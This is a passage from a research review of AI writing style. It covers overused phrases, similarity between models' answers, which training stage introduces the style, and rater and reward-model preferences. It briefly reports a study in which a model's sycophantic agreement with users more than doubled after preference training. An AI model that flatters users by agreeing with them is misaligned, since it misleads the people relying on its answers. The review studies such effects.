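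The 65% figure probably overstates how differently the families write. Under the twofold threshold, a phrase that one family uses at 2.1 times the human rate and another at 1.9 times counts as unique to the first. Phrases with the same rhetorical function also count separately. For example, Astra's "rather than" and Claude's "less like a ... and more like" count as two tells, although both are used to favour one description over another.

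Expressions also change between versions of one company's model. Astra had slightly more tells than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the tells found across the two models were common to both. Because the two lists are nearly equal in length, about three-fifths of Astra's tells were already present in Sol. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Across the three families, the average strength of 11 of the best-known tells fell by between 21% and 50%, but new expressions took their place.

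In an October 1 update, Druck and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the earlier models on 9,974 of the topics. Its writing had only 4% fewer tells than Opus 5's. "Is genuinely", which was common in Opus 5's writing, became 26 times rarer, while "can help you" became eight times as common. Opus 5.5 used "this matters" at 116 times the human rate. It also still overused contrasts, with "rather than simply" at 32 times the human rate and the pattern "is more than a ... it" at 98 times.

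The update also measured how far each model's overall word frequencies were from those of the human articles, with lower scores meaning more similar word use. Claude's score fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's rose from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra. The Economist had concluded in July that AI writing was becoming more like human prose with every update. Graphite's results support this conclusion for recent Claude models but not for GPT.

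### Similar answers to open questions

Studies of the ideas in models' answers give a different impression. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real questions with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They put 100 of these questions to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers per model to each question.

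The comparison used *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 0.81. Both described a range of phone cases with the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

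Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less remarkable than they look. The original study's only baseline was the similarity between answers to different questions, about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

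They also reanalysed the metaphor example, in which Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 new answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with many rarer images. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river. So the models concentrated on one idea even more than the description of two groups suggests. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often people would do so when asked the same question.

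Other studies compare models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarizes one in which Wenger and Kenett gave both groups standard creativity tasks. The models' answers were substantially more alike than the people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models and people rated emotions on a numerical scale. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another and at 0.47 with people's. Prose style cannot explain that agreement, since the answers were numbers.

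The similarity seems to be growing. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models that came from different companies and had similar release dates. They measured distance, which is 1 minus similarity. When the task was to think of unusual uses for an everyday object, the average distance fell substantially, from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 open questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, which cover a much wider range of requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

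### A model repeating itself

Repetition within a single model is easier to establish. For each model and question, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity between the 50 answers, and the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained an average of 0.805 with different models and prompts. The effect is smaller against Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline, but it remains. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of the original pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas.

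Some of this repetition depends on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would write. Among answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so the models spread their answers a little more evenly over much the same range of ideas.

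Grammar can be repetitive as well. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave post-trained models the headlines and first three words of *New York Times* articles and asked for opening paragraphs. The newspaper's own paragraphs used a wider variety of grammatical constructions than any model's. Part of this gap is expected because the newspaper has many writers, while each model is a single source. Still, someone who reads a model's text in many places is also reading a single source in place of many writers.

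### Similar content in different words

The embedding results are weak evidence about style because embeddings mostly capture subject and meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to different questions were almost as similar when different models wrote them (0.109) as when one model wrote both (0.111). Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's judgements of meaning but at only 0.14 with their judgements of form, which was not statistically significant.

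They therefore compared their 18 models on 25 separate measures. For each one, they calculated the average distance between two answers to the same question from the same model, between two such answers from different models, and between two answers picked at random from all questions and models. They combined these in one score:

score = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within a model)

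The score is 1 if answers from different models are as similar as answers from one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random pairs. For overall meaning, the score is (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
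| Mix of parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.72 |
| Shared sequences of words | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

The models say similar things with a similar mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives, but they choose different words and start and finish their answers differently. This fits both *Artificial Hivemind*, which measured meaning, and the classifiers of Sun and colleagues, which could rely on wording and openings. Most of the 18 models were open, and the few commercial ones were small versions, so the exact scores may not hold for the leading chatbots. The comparison also has no human answers, so it can't show whether the models resemble one another in grammar more than people would.

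Models can differ from people in the same direction even when a classifier can tell the models apart almost perfectly. Suppose people average 10 nominalizations per 1,000 words in some register, while three models average 18, 20 and 22, and each model's answers stay within half a point of its average. All three models use more nominalizations than people do, and each is closer to the other two than to people. A classifier could still name the right model every time, because the models' ranges don't overlap. If each model's answers varied by five points instead, the averages would be the same but the classifier would often be wrong.

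Models can therefore become easier to tell apart just by becoming more consistent. Qiu and colleagues found that this consistency increased between 2024 and 2026. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures, and it shrank on 17 of them. Differences between models also grew on 14 of the 21 measures where they changed significantly. But the overall meaning of answers converged across models, in line with the results of Patel and colleagues.

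## Which stage of training introduces the style

Some developers release a model both before and after post-training. Researchers can give the two versions the same prompt and count how often each uses a feature of the style. If post-training introduces that feature, it should be rare or absent in the base model and common in the post-trained one.

Most comparisons find that pattern in vocabulary and noun-heavy grammar. Em dashes and headings don't follow it consistently, and one preprint reports no significant change. Researchers also need a version of the model saved between supervised fine-tuning and preference training to find which part of post-training is responsible, but few developers release one.

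### Words and grammar

In the continuation test by Reinhart and colleagues, Llama 3's grammar was much closer to human writing before post-training than after. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of test on vocabulary. They gave the first half of each of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2 3B Base and to its post-trained version, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Each version wrote more than two million words of continuations.

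Of 32 words that earlier studies had called overused, 28 were more frequent in the post-trained model's text than in the base model's. The list counts forms of the same word separately, such as "delve" and "delves", so it contains only 25 different words, but nearly all of them became more frequent. "Underscore", for example, rose from about 10 occurrences to about 275. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words to 51.4, but the base figure represents about one occurrence, so the percentage increase means little.

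Some of the increases come from topic rather than style. "Radar" became about 27 times as frequent because several abstracts were about radar, and the post-trained model stayed on the subject while the base model did not. But of the 814 words that rose significantly, the post-trained model used 813 significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves. Staying on topic is unlikely to explain this, because the human authors stayed on topic too.

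In an earlier test, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) measured how easily Llama 2 predicts existing text, using about 10,000 human abstracts and versions of them that ChatGPT-3.5 had written from summaries. The base model scored 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's, where a lower score means easier prediction. The post-trained model scored 1.05 and 0.89, so it predicted ChatGPT's prose more easily than human prose. Meta and OpenAI trained these models separately, which suggests that post-training at both companies favoured similar prose. But the score covers the whole text, so it can't show whether the overused words caused the difference.

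Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They took one stretch of 50 words from each continuation, recorded which words appeared in it, and calculated how much of a word's overuse the base model could not explain:

shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

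H, B and I are the shares of human, base and post-trained stretches that contain the word. If a word appears in 10% of the human stretches, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the post-trained model's, the shift is the 8-point rise from base to post-trained minus the 2-point rise from human to base, or 6 percentage points. "Furthermore" shifted by 7.5 points and "crucial" by 5.2. Post-training doesn't explain the overuse of "suggest", because base models overused it by 9.6 points and post-trained models by 9.3. One possible cause of that overuse is that the researchers had every model choose the most probable next token, which may favour stock phrases.

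Across all words, the post-trained version was closer to human usage than the base version in five of the six families. For content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the base version was closer in four. Base models overused common grammatical words such as "that" and "be", and post-training partly corrected this. Post-training can therefore make a model's overall word use more human while making its choice of content words less so.

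*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measured style more broadly, on Biber's six dimensions. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing of all the models tested. On average, it differed from the human text about as much as two halves of the same human text differ from each other. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did well. Neither base model could write usable Czech, so the finding applies only to English. In Czech, the post-trained Claude 3 Opus scored best.

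The instructions in that study may explain part of the gap. The base models received only the human passage, while the post-trained models were also told to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Instructions can change a model's style considerably. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style became closer to GPT-4o's than to its own style under a short instruction, without any further training. Juzek and Ward avoided this problem by giving both versions of Llama the same prompt.

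### Em dashes and markdown

Post-training may not always make familiar tells such as em dashes more common. *The Last Fingerprint* compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words of essays, and the post-trained model used none in 9,241. That decrease could be chance, because if both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time. The post-trained rate of zero is more certain, because two post-trained Llama models wrote about 40,000 words for the same study without an em dash.

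Other companies' models behaved very differently. Twelve post-trained models wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction not to use markdown.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
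| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 reached 14.03. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the range of individual writers.

*The Last Fingerprint* explains the em dash as a remnant of markdown. A good deal of training text comes from code repositories and technical forums, which use several kinds of dashes to mark list items and section breaks. A base model could learn from this text to mark any boundary with a dash. Because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation, a model told to write plain prose can still use it. On this account, post-training then makes em dashes more or less frequent.

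GPT-4.1 fits the explanation well, since it dropped every heading and bullet point but kept 86% of its em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit it less well, because they dropped nearly all their em dashes under the same instruction. The explanation can also accommodate almost any result, because a high em dash rate counts as amplification and a low one as suppression. The paper acknowledges this difficulty. OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1's base model, so outsiders can't check whether post-training raised its em dash rate.

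Models from different companies range from using no em dashes to using more than ten per 1,000 words, even though their pre-training data come from broadly similar sources. Shared web text can't explain that range, and post-training probably accounts for much of it.

The markdown counts are harder to interpret because they seem to depend heavily on how the researchers ran the model. Llama's base model produced 28 markdown features, such as headings and bullets, while the post-trained model produced five. In the main test, the same post-trained model produced markdown at more than three times that rate.

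### Could four pairs have shown a change?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* argues that post-training is not the source of the style. The preprint compares four base models with post-trained versions on its 24 features. For each feature, it divides the model's rate by the rate in a sample of training text, then averages the 24 ratios.

| Pair | Base average | Post-trained average | Change | p |
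|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but three of the four averages more than doubled, including one that rose thirteenfold. The test may be unable to detect even an increase that large.

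The problem is that the features change so unevenly. Suppose post-training raises one of the 24 ratios and leaves the other 23 unchanged. An ordinary t-test divides the average change by its standard error, which grows as the individual changes become more uneven. Here both equal the increase divided by 24, so the t-statistic is always 1 and the p-value is about 0.33, however much the ratio rose. The OLMo data come close to this case, since headings alone make up more than four-fifths of the post-trained average.

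Combining the pairs wouldn't have helped much. Even if all four averages had risen, a test that only counted increases and decreases would have given a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The sizes of the changes are no more reliable than the p-values. The preprint compares OLMo with Dolma, where headings make up 0.000042% of tokens, but compares Llama and Mistral with another collection, The Pile, where headings make up 0.034%. OLMo's post-trained version used headings at about 2,100 times Dolma's rate, but only about 2.6 times The Pile's. The Mistral comparison also uses version 0.3 of the base model and version 0.2 of the post-trained one, so it doesn't show the same model before and after post-training.

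The preprint therefore can't rule out a large effect of post-training, but it does show that base models can overuse some of the same expressions. When prompted for essays on subjects such as remote work, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the rate in The Pile and began sentences with "However" at eight times the rate. The preprint attributes this partly to register, since every prompt was for an analytical essay, while The Pile contains many kinds of text. A person writing the same essays would also have used "However" more often than it appears in The Pile. The continuation tests avoid this mismatch.

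### What pre-training supplies

A base model has already learned to write tricolons and headings from its training text, so post-training doesn't have to teach them. The web has many product pages, press releases and fundraising appeals, and much of this promotional prose praises its subject in abstract nouns and groups of three. A base model given the first lines of a brochure can continue in the same style, just as it can continue a police report or a forum argument. It also learns markdown from technical websites.

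The training text as a whole is unlikely to make this style the default. Juzek and Ward checked 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and found them far less often in research abstracts, Wikipedia, and a collection of news and transcripts than in ChatGPT's writing. The words weren't especially common in any of the national varieties of English they checked either, which counts against a popular suggestion that "delve" came from Nigerian English. They did not check advertising, so models could still have learned some of the words from promotional pages. But a base model that had learned them there would mostly use them in promotional text, and Llama's post-trained version used them in medical abstracts.

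Web text written by chatbots is a newer source of the style. If a base model was built after ChatGPT's release, its training data may include a lot of this text, and it would learn the style as one more kind of writing. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of radioactive contamination. If newer base models have already learned some of the style, comparing them with their post-trained versions will underestimate what post-training contributed.

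There is a little evidence of such contamination. In the four-pair preprint, Pythia, a small base model, used the 24 features at an average of 1.1 times their rate in The Pile, the 2020 collection it was trained on. The newer base models averaged between 2.9 and 12.4 times the rate in their comparison text. But Pythia is much smaller, and The Pile is only a stand-in for the unpublished training data of Llama and Mistral. Llama 3.1 405B is recent enough that its training data could include chatbot text, yet its base version imitated human passages better than davinci-002 did. Training on chatbot prose may therefore teach a base model the style without making it the default.

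### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

A post-trained model has usually gone through both SFT and preference training, so comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect, not how much each stage contributed. In Llama, "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words before post-training to 124.9 after. If the rate was already 120 after SFT, then SFT caused nearly all of the increase, but if it was only 5, preference training did.

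Juzek and Ward attribute the increase mainly to preference training. They know of no evidence that SFT causes overuse, and people in their rating experiment slightly preferred abstracts with more of these words. The lack of evidence is a weak reason to discount SFT, which directly trains a model to reproduce the wording of its examples. Despite its name, the "Triangulated Preference Shift" score of Juzek and colleagues compares only human text, the base model and the final model, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

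The Allen Institute releases the intermediate versions of its OLMo and Tülu models, and a few other developers release some of theirs. Peng and colleagues used 12 versions from five model families to trace the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y". The construction became more frequent between the base model and SFT in all five families, and again after DPO in the two families that had a DPO version. If an increase and a decrease were equally likely at each of these seven steps, all seven would be increases less than 1% of the time.

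Some of the increase at SFT may instead arise because base models often fail to answer a question, and text that isn't an answer may rarely need the construction. The increases from these open training recipes were also small in absolute terms. Ten of the 12 versions used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts.

Zamaraeva and colleagues found no lasting increase in the use of "rather than" in English. They had three versions of Tülu 3 8B write papers from real titles and abstracts, the same task they gave the GPT and Claude models. The table covers 45 papers whose originals date from 2019.

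| Writer | Papers using "rather than" | Uses per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 9 of 45 | 0.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 3 of 45 | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 6 of 45 | 0.09 |
| Tülu 3 8B after final reinforcement learning | 3 of 45 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 45 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 of 45 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 of 45 | 0.75 |

Tülu's papers were only about 1,300 to 1,700 words long, although the prompt asked for 6,400. The phrase appeared so rarely in them that its apparent rise and fall around DPO could easily be chance, but the data do rule out a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used the phrase in every paper. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1.62 uses per 1,000 words, the phrase would have appeared about 120 times in the final Tülu model's 45 papers, but only three of those papers contained it.

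Every Tülu version used "rather than" more often when the titles and abstracts came from 2026 papers, probably because those abstracts contained it. Even then, the rate fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.21 in the final model.

Preference training alone therefore doesn't produce the heavy use of "rather than" in the newer commercial models. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect the companies' own preference data, partly because raters and reward models in open projects favour the phrase. The comparison can't confirm this, because the Claude models and the two newer GPT models are also more recent than Tülu 3. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, used the phrase about as rarely as Tülu 3 did. Newer pre-training text or larger model size could explain part of the difference.

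The same kind of test can detect an effect of preference training when one exists. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often versions of OLMo 3 7B agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final reinforcement learning stage.

Other effects appear at both stages. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model has to choose from as it writes. A lower number means more predictable text. In story writing by OLMo 2, the two stages reduced it by different amounts depending on the size of the model:

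| Model | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT had the larger effect in the smaller model and DPO in the bigger one. Both models came from one developer and wrote the same kind of text, so a result from a single model may not hold even for a closely related one. The branching factor also measures only how narrow a model's choice of next token is, and a model could write very predictably in any style.

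Later stages can also change a habit that began earlier. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up from their SFT examples. During DPO and reinforcement learning, some of these habits grew stronger and others grew weaker, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually comes last, so its effect is hard to separate from those of earlier stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 versions of the Olmo 3 7B model, six of which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. Counting the features of the house style in text from those six would show whether this kind of training can introduce any of the features on its own.

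Comparing versions of a model from every training stage shows when it acquired a habit, but not necessarily where the habit came from. Chatbots that write SFT examples, as they did for Tülu 3, have usually gone through preference training themselves. If those chatbots often used "underscore", Tülu 3 would learn the word during SFT, even if another developer's preference data had first made it common in the chatbots' writing.

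## What human and machine raters reward

If preference data made words such as "underscore" common, raters must have favoured responses that contained them. Companies seldom publish their raters' judgements, so researchers look for this preference in other ways. Some recruit people to do a similar rating task. Others search open preference datasets for features more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or change one feature of a response and see whether a reward model's score changes.

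In these tests, raters have shown weak preferences for the style's wording and stronger ones for its length and layout. Model raters often favour a feature much more than human raters do.

### A choice between two abstracts

Juzek and Ward tested vocabulary by asking people to choose between two abstracts on the same topic. They used GPT-4o to reduce 50 biomedical abstracts to keywords, and the post-trained Llama 3.2 to write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept only abstracts of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of 21 well-known AI words, such as "delve" and "realm", because readers may already dislike these words.

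The researchers then scored each abstract by how much the frequency of its words had increased between Llama's base and post-trained versions. The frequency of "reliance", for example, had increased by about 3,200%, so each use added 3.2 points. For 30 topics, participants saw a high-scoring abstract beside a low-scoring one. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

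AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Of two abstracts, participants chose the one with more model-favoured words 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant preference (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings. They note that other online studies have lost similar shares. The chi-square test also treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings.

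A further analysis, which did allow for differences between participants and between pairs, again estimated the preference at 52.4%. Its z-score of 33.2 compares that estimate with zero, but the relevant comparison is with an even split of 50%. The z-score implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.13.

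When the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. The pairs with "nuanced" also had much larger score differences, since a single use of the word adds 8.3 points, more than the average high-scoring abstract's total. If higher-scoring texts were more appealing, participants should have preferred them most strongly in these pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, though they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

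An earlier experiment by Juzek and Ward, with 201 participants in India, had a similar result for "delve". When one abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other about 58% of the time. Other overused words made no significant difference. But Juzek and Ward had told ChatGPT-3.5 to work several of these words into each abstract, which may have made the writing worse in other ways.

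### Contrasts in preference data

The recruits in these experiments only imitated the work of raters. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined judgements from four open preference datasets that developers have used in training. For each pair of responses, they recorded which forms of antithesis appeared in the chosen and rejected responses, then estimated how much each form changed a response's odds of being chosen, after controlling for length.

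| Form | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

The brackets show who did the rating. An odds ratio of 1 means the form made no difference. If two responses were otherwise equally likely to win, a ratio of 1.37 would give the one with "rather than" a 58% chance, and a ratio of 1.09 would give it 52%. Juzek and Ward's 52.4% corresponds to a ratio of 1.10, so the preferences for single words and for contrasts are similar in size.

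People favoured "rather than" more than the two GPT judges did. Raters favoured "not only X but Y" in all four datasets. But a response that contains a contrast may also be better in other ways. Someone who asks whether to rent or buy a home needs an answer that compares the two, and a good comparison will often use "rather than". The analysis cannot separate a preference for the phrase from a preference for the comparison.

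Raters' preferences also don't match the phrases that have spread. HelpSteer3's raters favoured "instead of" at least as much as "rather than", but compared with 2019, research papers now use "instead of" less and "rather than" about seven times as often. A general preference for contrasts would not explain this difference between near-synonyms.

Tülu 3's preference data slightly favoured "rather than" (a ratio of 1.09), but the finished model used the phrase no more often than it had after supervised fine-tuning. The preference may have been too weak to have a visible effect.

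### The same sentence with and without a contrast

Zamaraeva and colleagues avoided some of these problems by editing single sentences. They took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from research papers and made two altered versions of each. One left out the contrast, and the other replaced it with neutral wording of about the same length. For example, "The gap reflects topic rather than style" would become "The gap reflects topic" in the first version and "The gap reflects topic in most cases" in the second. Four open reward models then scored all three versions as replies to a request for the paper's next sentence.

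| Reward model | Gain from the "rather than" clause | Gain from a neutral clause | Sentences where "rather than" beat the neutral clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 70% |

Both gains are relative to the shortened sentence. Reward models use different scales, so the gains are comparable only within a row. In every row, the gain from the neutral clause was more than half the gain from the contrast, so much of the reward was for having more text. The rest might be for the contrast itself or for the content of the original clause. Content can't be ruled out because each sentence had only one replacement, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote to fit a space meant for a different clause.

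On sentences from 2019, only two of the four reward models clearly scored the contrast higher than the neutral clause. All four are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so other reward models may behave differently.

Three of the four reward models gave a larger bonus to uses of "rather than" that annoyed one of the study's two annotators than to uses that annotator accepted. Sorting the uses by the other annotator's labels showed no such difference.

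### Honesty and the cost of repetition

Zamaraeva and colleagues think that asking a model to be honest may encourage contrasts. UltraFeedback can be used to test this because its developers gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty or helpfulness, along with the user's request. Since the principles were assigned at random, a difference in wording between responses written under different principles is an effect of the instruction.

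Telling models to be honest, instead of helpful, raised the odds of a response using "rather than" by 15% and "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Models told to be honest therefore corrected claims more and built them up less. A separate instruction to state a level of confidence increased none of these forms, so the effect seems to come from the general idea of honesty, not from reporting uncertainty.

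This test used models from 2023 and found a small effect on "rather than". It also measured the effect of asking for honesty in a prompt, which may differ from the effect of rewarding it in training. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 judge scored honesty as one of four qualities, but the table above shows that it neither favored nor penalized "rather than".

From these results, Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that heavy use of the phrase is a side effect of comparing responses in pairs. Suppose a resident asks what it would cost to open the library on Sundays. Two replies give the same figure, but one adds that it is "a rough estimate rather than a budget". This addition, which Zamaraeva and colleagues call a disavowal, rejects a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A rater who sees it once may see it as a sign of care and choose that reply. The model then learns to add disavowals, but no rater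 reads the hundreds of replies that contain them.

Readers of long texts encounter the repetition, and each use is another chance to annoy them. If each use has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, independently of the others, a text with *k* uses has a 1 − 0.9^*k* chance of annoying that reader at least once. That is 10% for one use and 57% for eight, the average number in a 2026 paper. Using the real counts and each annotator's own rate of annoyance, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of 2026 papers would annoy one of their annotators at least once and 42% would annoy the other. For 2019 papers, both figures are about 1% or less.

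Disavowals seem especially irritating. In a set that mixed human papers with papers by GPT models, one annotator marked 52% of the disavowals as annoying and 9% of the other uses. The second annotator marked 21% and 5%. None of the 40 uses from 2019 was a disavowal, but 19 of the 67 by GPT-5.6 Sol were.

The conjecture explains how a habit can survive even though readers dislike it, but it assumes that raters like a single disavowal, which nobody has tested directly. Raters don't see how repetitive the habit becomes because they usually compare short responses and judge each pair separately. Pairwise comparison itself isn't quite the problem, since a rater who compared two complete papers could easily penalize the one with 14 disavowals. If the conjecture is right, raters should prefer a paragraph with one disavowal to the same paragraph without it, but prefer a long report without disavowals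 to one full of them.

### Confidence, length and layout

Researchers knew about broader biases of this kind before they studied single phrases. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and in either simple or complex language. Separate groups of native English speakers then rated the answers for quality, assertiveness and complexity. Quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and at 0.53 with complexity, and the cautious answers received the lowest ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation does not show whether raters think an answer is good because it sounds sure, or whether an answer sounds sure because it is good. The raters also overlooked more errors in assertive answers.

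A larger set of ratings from the same year suggests that length matters most. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people in 35 countries scored answers from 21 models from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual scored 5.6 points higher, while a similar increase in lists and headings added 1.9 points. Language typical of refusals lowered scores by 2.1 points.

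Cautious phrases made almost no difference, at 0.05 points. This suggests that raters don't reward every display of care, although Chen and colleagues counted caveats in general, not disavowals that use "rather than".

The median answer in PRISM had 57 words. People who preferred the longer of two answers this short may have wanted more information, and they might not prefer longer answers from today's chatbots, which often write several hundred words. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.8 points. In written comments, about 24% of participants asked for more detail at least once, and 7% asked for something shorter.

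People and models differ more clearly on layout. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) drew its human evidence from about 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Lists appeared in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones, and bold type appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. Winning answers were also longer, at 192 words against 160, so length may explain some of the difference in layout.

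Zhang and colleagues tested models as raters by removing one kind of formatting from an answer without changing anything else. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. Five of the six open preference models they tested chose bold at least 77% of the time.

Reward models can pick up a bias toward lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every response containing a list from a reward model's training pairs, and the model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the response with a list always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time.

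### Where people and models disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, gave people and models the same controlled test. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. When the question was why exercise is healthy, for example, the plain answer was that exercise helps maintain a healthy blood pressure, while the version with jargon used the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For every feature except vagueness, the judges lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

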